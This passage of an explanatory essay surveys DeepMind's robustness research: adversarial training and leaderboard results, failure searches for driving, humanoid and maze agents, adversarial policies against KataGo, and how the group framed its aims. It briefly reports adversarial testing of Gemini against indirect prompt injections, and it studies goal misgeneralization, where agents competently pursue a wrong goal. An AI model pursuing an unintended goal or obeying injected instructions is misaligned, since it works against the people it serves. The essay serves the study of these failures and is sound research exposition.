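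They also want researchers to count an image as a failure if any of the attacks they try succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and a different attack succeeds on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, even though the model has a failure near every image.

According to Carlini and colleagues, people test defences for at least three reasons: to stop real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines still are from human perception. The second reason applies even if nobody wants to attack the system. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines call for adaptive attacks whatever the reason for testing, so using attacks doesn't by itself make the DeepMind group's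 work security research.

Rules of this kind can also mislead researchers. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs of masking, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, and warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had come to wrongly treat the absence of these signs as proof that nothing was masked. Adaptive attacks can also be weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence whose developers' adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence. That result should have raised suspicion, because knowing the defence ought to make an attack stronger.

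### Adversarial training since 2018

Each step of adversarial training lowers L̂(f), the loss on the images that an attack, usually PGD, has just produced. The attack must therefore be fast and keep finding failures as the network changes. SPSA would be much too slow, which is another reason to want transparent models.

The DeepMind group then studied how far adversarial training could go. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks, mostly on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They found several small improvements rather than a single breakthrough. Averaging a network's weights during training added 1.41 percentage points to accuracy under attack, using a smoother activation function than ReLU added 0.8, and larger networks also helped. Together, such changes raised the best accuracy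 under attack from 53.74% to 57.20%. Among networks also trained on half a million extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10, the best result rose from 59.53% to 65.88%.

A weak test could easily have misled the group about one of their networks. The network, trained with a loss function called MART, kept 71.08% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, which would have looked like a clear record. Under the group's strongest combination of attacks, it kept 60.63%.

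The extra photographs came from a collection that is no longer available because some of its images were offensive. To do without it, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, had it produce new pictures, and used an ordinary classifier to label them. They then ran adversarial training on the real and generated pictures together. Accuracy under attack reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier network trained without outside data. Even extremely blurry pictures, drawn from a simple statistical summary of each class, raised a smaller network's accuracy under attack by 0.93 points.

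PixelDefend had also used a generative model, but kept it in the finished system, between the picture and the classifier, where it masked the gradient. In the 2021 method the generative model only supplies training data, so the finished network is an ordinary one that PGD can attack directly. A third DeepMind paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), got good results by combining altered copies of the training pictures with weight averaging.

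RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such networks using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use gradients. It also lowers a network's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. These are its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026.

| Network | Extra pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and others, 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
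| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | outside photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, 2021 | outside photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Current best, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The current best network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It uses the same approach as DeepMind's 2021 work, at a larger scale and with better generated pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026.

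Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat, though less than verified training does. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds accuracy gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points.

Larger networks and more data probably won't solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted a curve to their accuracy under attack. The curve levels off at about 90%. They estimate that reaching this level would take 25,000 of the AI chips then in use about 3,000 years.

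They also ran a small study in which people did no better than their best network on some of the pictures that had fooled it. They estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people after the attack. The definition of adversarial risk assumes that the right label stays the same throughout the box. At 8/255 on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that assumption sometimes fails, and the leaderboard then counts a reasonable answer as a mistake.

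### What a failed attack proves

According to Athalye and colleagues, an attacker needs only one successful attack to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An attack counts if the altered picture lies within the radius that the developers specified and the original label still fits, even if the method is inelegant or its inventor doesn't know why it works.

A failed attack shows only that one search, with a certain amount of computing, found nothing. It is stronger evidence for a defence if the search was likely to find any failure that existed. There is some reason for confidence in adversarial training, because many researchers have attacked it with different methods for years. Even so, the measured accuracy of Madry's adversarially trained network has fallen from 47% in the tests by Athalye and colleagues to 44.04% under the best known attack.

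The network in second place on RobustBench is a more recent example. It is the record network with an added component, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. AutoAttack left it with 75.28% accuracy, which would be a new record. Another attack used the method Athalye's team introduced in 2018, replacing the added component with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. It cut accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse.

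Google DeepMind applies the same practice to its language model Gemini, which attackers may try to manipulate with instructions hidden in emails or web pages. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapt their attacks to each defence, because many defences that do well on a fixed set of tests fail against slightly changed attacks. They find that adversarial training helps but is not enough on its own.

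For a few networks, a verifier can prove a minimum accuracy under attack, which failed attacks can't do. RobustBench lists one such network, which Zhang, Chen and others trained for verification. Its accuracy is 32.64% under the attacks tried, and a verifier can guarantee 32.24%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures remain in doubt. The leaderboard gives no proven figure for the record network. The tests show only that its true accuracy under attack is at most 73.71%, though it is probably not far below that, given how many kinds of attack have stopped near there.

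## Simulator searches: finding rare failures of trained agents

A reinforcement-learning agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, whereas a classifier gives one answer per picture, and a run that begins well can still end in a crash. Developers usually test these agents by running them from randomly chosen starting conditions and averaging the results. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (December 2018), Uesato and colleagues showed that this can miss catastrophic failures entirely, even when testing takes as long as training.

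### Why random testing misses rare failures

If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, the chance that N random episodes contain no failure at all is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ.

One of the agents in the study had to keep a simulated human body standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. After 110,000 random episodes, a tester would still have a 37% chance of having seen no fall. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 330,000 episodes, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Training the agent had taken fewer than 300,000. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of seeing no failure after 2/p episodes above 50%. This looks like a slip, since the formula gives e⁻², or about 14%.)

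The worse a failure would be, the more testing it takes to show that an agent is safe enough to deploy. The paper gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in that distance. Checking this would take at least 100 million miles of test driving, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

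### The failure predictor

The researchers' answer was to choose the starting conditions instead of drawing them blindly. A tester can pick the start x, such as the shape of a race track or the pose of a body, but can't control the chance events that follow. The failure predictor is a learned function f that estimates

f*(x) = the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x.

Computing f takes far less time than running an episode, so a tester can screen thousands of starts and run the agent only on the ones that look dangerous.

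A network needs examples of failure to learn f, and the final agent provides very few. Another 300,000 episodes with the standing agent would yield about three falls. So the researchers reused episodes from training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They discarded the earliest episodes, where it failed constantly, and kept the last 150,000 for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. Each example recorded the episode's start, its outcome, and θ, a description of how far the agent's training had got and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions.

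A simplified case shows why it can work. Suppose that

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g measures how hard a start is and h how prone a version is to fail. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its episodes contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final agent's h is hard to estimate, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same number. It doesn't change which starts look most dangerous, and it cancels out when the predictor is used to estimate risk.

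For the humanoid, where failures were rarest, the predictor looked up the 32 most similar starts in the training record and gave closer ones more weight:

f(x) = (b + weight of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + weight of all the neighbours).

The network also learns the constant b, which matters when no similar start is on record. All the weights are then close to zero and f is close to 1/2, far above the agent's average rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes. The search therefore tests unfamiliar starts first.

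### Searching for a failure

The driving agent raced alone in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, on tracks that a program generated from 12 numbers. It failed if it hit a wall. The humanoid, a body with 21 movable joints, started from one of about 60 million recorded standing poses and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The search could only use tracks and poses from the distribution that the test was meant to cover, so the failures it found could also have occurred in ordinary runs. The simulator registers crashes and falls, so nobody had to judge whether the right answer had changed, as they would with heavily altered pictures.

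For each episode, the researchers drew a fresh batch of 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the predictor were perfect, it would be quickest to run the agent on the single worst start repeatedly until it failed, but an imperfect predictor could be wrong about that start. They tested five agents in each domain. The table gives median numbers of episodes.

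| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up in episodes (median over agents) | 198 | 3,100 |
| Expected time, random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Expected time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The gains in clock time are 27-fold and 61-fold, smaller than the gains in episodes because most of the time now goes into training the predictor. The number of episodes would matter more to a tester who had to run a real car.

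A simpler method is to rerun the starts on which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to handle every recorded start but still fell from others. The predictor therefore does better because it can pick out new starts that resemble the old failures.

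Choosing from batches ten times larger cut the median search to 3 episodes for driving and 11 for the humanoid. If the predictor's most extreme predictions had been mostly errors, choosing more selectively would have slowed the search.

### Estimating how often an agent fails

A single failure shows that an agent can fail, but a developer also needs to know how often. For this the researchers used importance sampling, in which the tester runs the agent more often on dangerous starts and gives each failure there less weight. If P(x) is the normal probability of a start and Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it, then

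estimate of p = average over episodes of [P(x)/Q(x)] · C,

where C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure from a start that the tester draws ten times too often counts one tenth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure rate, as long as Q gives some chance to every start from which the agent can fail. A bad predictor can't shift that average, but it can make single estimates very unreliable.

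The best Q is the one that makes the estimates vary least. Their variance depends on Q only through

the sum, over starts x, of P(x)² f*(x) / Q(x),

and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that this sum is smallest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f*(x).

So if one start is 100 times as likely to end in failure as another, the tester should oversample it 10 times as much. Drawing in proportion to f* itself would sample the safer start too rarely, and its rare failures would then carry large weights and make the estimate noisy.

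The possible saving is easy to work out in a simple case. Let 0.1% of starts be risky, with a failure one time in 100, and let the agent never fail from the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. With random starts, the variance of a single episode's result is about 10⁻⁵. With ideal sampling, every episode begins from a risky start and has a weight of 0.001, so the variance is

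0.001² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 10⁻⁸.

The tester therefore needs only about a thousandth as many episodes for the same accuracy. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate takes about 10 million random episodes, or about 10,000 chosen with the best Q. The reduction comes entirely from skipping safe starts. If the agent were equally likely to fail from every start, the best Q would equal P, and a predictor would not reduce the number of episodes needed.

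The tester draws a start at random, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on the starts kept. The researchers measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The predictor cut this number from 11,000 to 750 for driving (14-fold) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (34-fold). They had determined the true rates by running 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes.

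Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictor covered all the ways in which the agents failed, since a badly undersampled kind of failure would make the estimates vary wildly. That variation would show up over enough repetitions, but a single test can look fine. Suppose half of the risky starts in the simple case above are crouched poses and half are twisted ones. The predictor is right about the crouched poses but gives every other pose, including the twisted ones, a risk of one in ten billion. In more than 99% of tests of 10,000 episodes, no fall from a twisted pose turns up, and the estimate comes out near half the true rate, which would pass a check that allows a factor of three. In the remaining tests, one such fall makes the estimate about 60 times too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over many tests up to the true rate.

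The researchers mention some protection against this. A predictor trained on weaker versions of the agent tends to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it. A tester can also run random episodes alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing, and use their result if they produce several failures.

They also used the estimates to choose between agents. They took 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different times during one training run. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36, although their true failure rates differed. With the predictor, the researchers could pick a version that was over three times as robust. Taking the latest version would have been a poor choice, because reliability didn't improve steadily during training. The researchers' explanation is that an agent rarely fails when it trains from random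 starts, so training does little to remove the remaining failures.

### Mazes that should have been easy

A second DeepMind project searched for failures without a predictor. Ruderman and colleagues studied agents that navigated computer-generated mazes from a first-person view and, on average, did as well as people. The researchers used a gradient-free search to find changes to the mazes that would lower an agent's expected reward.

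The search found mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure. The mazes the search found were not especially complicated, and the agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls, which should make a maze easier. This weakness was not apparent from the agents' human-level average score, since people who can find their way through a complicated maze can usually manage a simple one.

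Mazes that caused one agent to fail often caused others to fail too, including agents with a significantly different network design. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from an accident in one network's weights. A shared bias in the training mazes is a more plausible cause, and Ruderman and colleagues had set out to look for such biases.

The maze search serves a different purpose from the predictor. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, point out that it produces mazes that could not occur under the training distribution. Failures in those mazes don't count toward the failure rate p, which covers only starts that the agent would normally meet. But they show that the agent hasn't learned to navigate in general, which matters if someone uses it in a building with a layout that the maze generator wouldn't have produced.

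In both projects, the agent can fail without an opponent, simply because it meets a sharp bend or an awkward pose. The search is only a way to find these cases in advance. In this respect, the work is closer to reliability engineering than to security.

### Do strong agents fail as weak ones did?

The predictor relies on the assumption that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. Uesato and colleagues say that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Their results support the assumption for driving and standing, and the fact that several agents failed in the same mazes also supports it.

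Biagiola and Tonella tested the approach on three other agents, which parked a car, made a humanoid walk and drove around a track. Their tool, Indago, also trains a classifier on successes and failures from the training record. Uesato and colleagues sample many starting conditions and pick the one with the highest predicted risk, whereas Indago changes a starting condition step by step to raise its predicted risk. Indago found 50% more failures than the DeepMind method, and more varied ones. So the training record was useful for finding failures in these agents too, and sampling had missed some of the failures it could help find.

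In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the record more directly by running the final agent on 4,547 parking layouts from a training log. It passed 71 that the log listed as failures and failed 20 that the log listed as passes. It failed about 64 layouts overall (1.4%), so nearly a third of its failures were on layouts that an earlier version had handled. This shows that an old log is a poor substitute for running the current agent, which is how earlier evaluations of such predictors had used it, according to Xu and colleagues. It doesn't refute the assumption, because the predictor only needs similar layouts to have failed, not the same one, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues add that a search like Indago's, which starts from recorded failures, can also end up rediscovering them, so its advantage may be smaller than it seems.

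Their own predictor, DreamTest, learns from every step in the training log how the surroundings change and how the agent responds, rather than learning only which layouts led to failure. It then simulates several episodes for a new layout and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. With the same number of real simulator runs, the best searches using DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the best alternatives on the parking task, 22% more on the humanoid task and 79% more on the driving task. DreamTest also learns the agent's behaviour from the training log, so it relies on the same assumption.

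Nicholas, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, found the assumption plausible but gave a case where it would fail. If an agent learns late in training how to start a car, any situation with a car in it becomes far more dangerous.

For this agent, using the predictor could be worse than having none. Earlier versions met many cars but never caused an accident with one, because they couldn't drive. The training record therefore contains many similar starts, all passes, so the safeguard for unfamiliar starts doesn't apply. The predictor assigns a very low risk to starts with cars, so the search avoids them, whereas random testing would try them as often as they occur. In the simplified formula, g has changed during training, so the network learns the wrong g from data on weaker versions.

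The method tends to miss any failure that requires an ability the earlier versions lacked. This matters little for a humanoid that only has to stand, because a better agent mostly makes the same mistakes less often. But if an agent keeps acquiring new skills, the missed failures may be the most serious ones. The method also can't find failures that occur only under conditions outside the test distribution, or that fall outside the simulator's definition of failure.

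### Opponents that beat Go programs

In games, another player can create the difficult situation. Adam Gleave said in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP that anyone able to add noise to a robot's sensor readings would have easier ways to break it. He and his colleagues therefore limited the attacker to the ordinary actions of a second agent in the same environment. Those actions affect what the victim observes, which was enough to make it fail in surprising ways.

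*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) applied this to KataGo, a Go program. The researchers trained an adversary only to beat one fixed version of it. Their first adversary exploited the rules about passing and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). When they patched that weakness and trained again, the new adversary found an unrelated one involving groups of stones arranged in a ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of games against the unpatched version when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

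KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to the program's training, a form of adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring attack won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. The developer trained on positions from that attack as well, but another ring attack, with a larger and more oblong group, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when it examined 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the training made attacks harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness.

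Strong agents failed here much as earlier ones had, which is some evidence for the assumption of related failures. The researchers made both of the later adversaries by further training one from May 2023, so what it had learned about an older KataGo was still useful against newer, retrained versions. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, because a search that begins from an old attack is likely to find variations on it.

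The Go results are also closer to a security problem than the crashes and falls. A ring-shaped group that confuses KataGo is unlikely to come up in ordinary play, so an opponent has to steer the game towards it. But the adversary used only legal moves, and ordinary games had not revealed the weakness in a program far above human strength.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The falling humanoid and the crashing car fail at something they were trained to do. Paul Christiano calls such failures benign, however much damage they cause, and contrasts them with malign failures, in which a system competently pursues something its designers did not intend. Later work applied searches over environments to malign failures.

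*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent, drawn as a mouse, that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so an agent that heads for the corner does almost as well in training as one that heads for the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking agent runs efficiently to an empty corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

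Ordinary training maximises average reward, which barely penalises a mistake that is rare in training. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, running to the corner lowers average reward by at most 0.01. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore still produce an agent with the wrong goal.

The remedy is to have an adversary choose the mazes. Its aim is to maximise regret,

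regret in a maze = the best reward any agent could get there − the reward this agent gets.

A corner-seeking agent has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the agent learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. The best possible agent that can see which maze it is in has no regret in any maze. An agent within 0.01 of that ideal in its worst maze is therefore within 0.01 of the best reward under any mixture of mazes, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

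An adversary that only lowers the agent's reward, as Ruderman and colleagues' search did, can succeed by choosing mazes that are impossible to solve, which teach the agent nothing. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because an impossible maze has zero regret, since the best possible reward is as low as the agent's own.

In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. The most advanced one, ACCEL, makes small edits to the mazes with the highest regret and trains on the results. When the researchers gave it exact regret values, it succeeded at every nonzero share they tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

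Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can already solve the maze. Without one, the researchers estimated the best possible reward by the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in that maze. This estimate was poor in a harder task, where the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. In training there are few keys and many chests, so taking every key is sensible, but in the test there are many keys and few chests. An agent seldom does well there by luck, so its highest reward is low and the regret looks small, much as a weak attack makes an image classifier look more robust than it is. In this task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

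The adversary can also keep choosing mazes where the agent cannot improve because it lacks information. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones in which the agent has to guess which arm holds the goal. An agent that must guess always has some regret, so the adversary chose T-mazes almost exclusively and the agent did poorly on ordinary ones. Their method stops choosing T-mazes once the agent does as well in them as it can.

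Explaining such a failure is also much harder than finding it. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and others, agents trained to reach a yellow diamond tended to choose a yellow line over a red diamond when later given the choice. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes to explain this one preference. They traced it to how the agents detect the goal through a particular colour channel of the image.

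The regret-based methods search for wrong goals instead of accidents, but they need a reward that is correct even in the rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a reward and acknowledge that real ones may be wrong in unusual cases. If the designers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the adversary would have found no regret in an agent that went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

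## What the papers and researchers said the work was for

Searching for worst-case inputs can help a company that expects hackers, a carmaker that wants fewer crashes, or a researcher who worries about agents with the wrong goals, so the method alone doesn't show which purpose the DeepMind group had. Its members explained their purposes in paper introductions, a blog post and an interview, and their citations and acknowledgements show whom they were reading and talking to. Colleagues who worked on alignment also wrote about how they hoped to use the results.

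### The dangers named in the publications

The table covers five of the group's papers and its March 2019 post. ICML and ICLR are general machine learning conferences, and UAI is a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) cites the dual verification paper as a UAI paper.

| Publication | Danger named at the start | Hostile person assumed? | Link to alignment or safety writing | Venue |
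|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, on weak attacks, February 2018 | A catastrophic failure where the stakes are very high | No, the "adversary" is a search procedure | Cites and thanks Paul Christiano | ICML 2018 |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, on dual verification, March 2018 | Altered inputs that fool a network where safety is critical | Unclear, asks for guarantees against "any adversary" | None in the introduction or related work | UAI 2018 |
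| Gowal and colleagues, on interval bounds, 2018 | Small changes that cause confident mistakes | Unclear, discusses attacks but no attacker | None in the related work | Preprint |
| Uesato and colleagues, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, December 2018 | Rare accidents, as with self-driving cars | No | Cites a paper on adversarial examples that Christiano co-wrote | Submitted to ICLR 2019, early version at a security workshop |
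| Ruderman and colleagues, on mazes | Agents that have failed to generalise | No | Workshop built on DeepMind's safety framework | Safe machine learning workshop, ICLR 2019 |
| Kohli and colleagues, March 2019 post | Bugs that average test scores don't reveal | Covers malicious and natural failures | Thanks Jan Leike and Vishal Maini | DeepMind's website and safety blog |

In most of the six papers, the concern is a model that performs well on average but makes rare, serious mistakes. None opens with a person who wants to break the system or with a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

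Introductions are weak evidence of researchers' private motives, because researchers write them to persuade reviewers. By 2018, reviewers at machine-learning conferences knew altered images as a standard problem, and any of them would understand an example about a self-driving car. A group that worried mainly about AGI might have written much the same introductions, so neither leaving out AGI nor including a general phrase about high stakes proves much.

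Decisions about how to run an experiment are better evidence of what the work was for, since researchers have to give something up to make them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the search could use only starting conditions that the agent might meet in normal use. Uesato and colleagues point out that earlier work on adversarial examples in reinforcement learning had no such limit. The limit makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the agent will crash in ordinary service. Someone defending the agent against attackers would have little reason to adopt it, because attackers are free to choose unusual inputs.

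The paper's related work section covers tests of self-driving car components, collision estimates in robotics and the statistics of rare events, and a passage in the appendix is headed "Learning highly reliable agents". Many earlier papers had questioned whether small changes to pixels were a realistic test. Uesato and colleagues also hoped that simulators, which register failures automatically, would let other researchers study adversarial examples without the usual limit to small changes.

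The papers on verification use more of the language of attack and defence, but they also describe wider aims. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of a network whose output must never fall when an input rises, a property that could matter even if no one is attacking the network. Gowal and colleagues end by calling their work a step towards "specification-driven ML", in which developers train a model to satisfy stated properties as well as to fit examples. In the March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues add that training for stated properties could be much more efficient than leaving a model to learn them from data, which is a reason to do the work even if safety is not a concern.

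### Contact with alignment researchers

The February 2018 paper has the clearest link to alignment writing. Uesato and colleagues cite "Red teams", a 2016 post on Christiano's AI alignment blog, and thank him for early discussion of their ideas.

The citation comes in a paragraph about transparency. Interpretability researchers usually want models that a person can understand, while Uesato and colleagues want models whose failures an efficient attack can find. Uesato and colleagues suggest the two fields could exchange ideas, because researchers in both want models that are easy to analyse. They also suggest using obscurity, their measure of what an attack misses, to estimate how easily another program can analyse a model. This is close to Christiano's interest in worst-case guarantees, and it applies even when there is no attacker.

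The citation and the thanks would have done little to win over a reviewer, so they are better evidence of real interest than the introduction is. Still, the people thanked may have helped for many reasons. The same list includes János Kramár, who had co-written the paper *The AGI containment problem*, and two developers of the guided denoiser, one of the defences that Uesato and colleagues broke.

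The other papers have weaker links to alignment. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* comes closest to citing alignment work when it cites a paper on adversarial examples without a fixed radius, which Christiano wrote with Nicholas Carlini, Ian Goodfellow and others. When Dvijotham and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues describe earlier work, they discuss only adversarial examples and verification. A paper about computing bounds has little need to mention alignment, so the omission doesn't show a lack of interest in it.

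Kohli had also worked directly with alignment researchers. In 2018 he and Jan Leike co-authored a paper, led by Dzmitry Bahdanau, on learning rewards from language instructions. The work concerned how an agent can learn what people want, but Kohli's part in it doesn't show that he saw the robustness papers as part of the same project.

### Natural failures and attackers

In the March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues compare their tests to red-teaming, in which an organisation has its own testers attack its systems. But they say their tests cover natural failures as well as malicious ones, for example where an agent has not learned to generalise. They conclude from the work on crashes, falls and mazes that developers need systems "secure against natural failures, not only against adversaries", using a word from security for what is largely a reliability problem.

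Kohli returned to the point a few months later in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. He was explaining what AI developers could learn from software, where developers can't just hope that nobody finds a defect they know about. "Nature will find your bug or the adversary will find your bug", he said, and either way the developer suffers the consequences. He agreed with Wiblin that some people look for defects on purpose and that many users will run into them by accident.

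Kohli counted attackers among his reasons for the work, so security supplied part of its motivation as well as vocabulary. But an attacker was one of two ways a defect could lead to harm, and his group wanted to find the defect before either happened.

The post ends with four directions for future work. Two are broad engineering aims: public tools that show engineers how a system might fail, and tests that go beyond small changes to images. The other two are closer to alignment research. In one, AI systems would learn specifications from people's evaluations. In the other, AI would help test and verify AI, so that checking can keep up as systems become more complex.

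That last idea resembles recursive reward modelling, a proposal by Leike and other alignment researchers at DeepMind in which agents trained on simpler tasks help a user judge the work of a more capable agent. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, because Kohli and colleagues thank Leike for contributing to their post, though they don't say what he contributed.

### Kohli's account of the work

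Wiblin told listeners in his introduction that he worried about increasingly autonomous AI systems, and that DeepMind's products might one day influence the future more than people do. Kohli was therefore speaking to an audience strongly interested in long-term risk.

Kohli said that when he arrived at DeepMind, he saw how much powerful work was going on there and concluded that it was extremely important to stress-test the techniques before anyone used them in the real world. DeepMind's founders supported this, and it became his first focus. By 2019 he also led the company's science programme, which included work on protein structure.

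The best-known idea from the interview is that safety is part of building AI, just as making sure a bridge stays up is part of building the bridge and not a job for a separate group of engineers. The page that accompanies the interview presents this as Kohli's view, but Wiblin made the comparison, which he had heard from someone else, and Kohli agreed with it, saying "Yeah, absolutely."

Kohli argued that safety work makes ambitious uses of AI possible, although he said many people see it as a tax on developers. He compared it to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. A driver without a seat belt will almost certainly get through one kilometre unharmed, he told Wiblin, but a driver with one is much more likely to finish the whole trip. He is right that small risks add up. If the chance of a serious crash is one in 100,000 per kilometre, it is about 33% over 40,000 kilometres.

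This is an engineer's argument for reliability, and it also suits an AI company because it implies that safety and commercial progress need not conflict. Kohli may well have believed it, but as a research leader at DeepMind, he had reasons to say it even if he did not.

He went further and said that machine learning in general and the robustness problem "are not different from each other". He said every practitioner should ask whether a system generalises. He described machine learning as a translation service that takes a specification, often only a set of examples, and returns a system that is supposed to satisfy it. He agreed when Wiblin asked whether work that improves capabilities usually improves safety or alignment too.

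On this view, an unsafe system is a bad translation, and there is almost no boundary between safety research and ordinary research. This makes it hard to label the group's work from Kohli's statements. He spoke of "value alignment or specification consistency" as terms from long-term and near-term safety for problems that are similar at a basic level, so he could have called his work alignment research without changing it. Someone who reserves "alignment" for work on systems that might knowingly cause harm would not accept that label.

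Wiblin came close to this distinction when he said that Windows 98 stopped when it failed, whereas a machine-learning system might carry on doing things nobody intended or noticed. Kohli answered that ordinary software has the same problem, for example when a program never halts, and that he wouldn't distinguish between the two. Both of these are still malfunctions, and Kohli did not address the possibility that a system might carry on because it was competently pursuing a different goal.

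When Wiblin asked about DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, Kohli said its work differed from his own team's mainly in timing. The safety team looked at very hard problems that would arise in a few years, including whether a powerful system's aims match its user's, while his team looked at problems that were already happening. The teams worked closely and shared techniques. Wiblin remarked that two years earlier, many people had told him that near-term work wouldn't necessarily help with long-term problems. Kohli said people were gradually realising that many of the problems were shared, though he gave the language for specifying an AGI's task as an exception.

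Wiblin also asked whether there was a case for delaying some capabilities research until more safety work was done. Kohli said it depended on context. In his view, developers ought to understand a system before they use it where safety is critical, but they can reasonably experiment to find out what is possible. On this view, the danger comes mainly from deployment. A researcher who expected an advanced system to cause harm during development would probably have answered differently.

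Kohli stressed his links with AGI safety in the interview. He had good reason to, because it was his listeners' main concern, so those remarks deserve some caution. His statement that his team worked on today's problems is more convincing, because it made the work sound less relevant to that concern.

### How DeepMind's alignment researchers placed the work

DeepMind's safety researchers counted robustness as a safety problem before Kohli's group released any of the papers in the table. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, included robustness to adversaries among its problems in November 2017. This makes it less likely that somebody later attached the label "safety" to security research.

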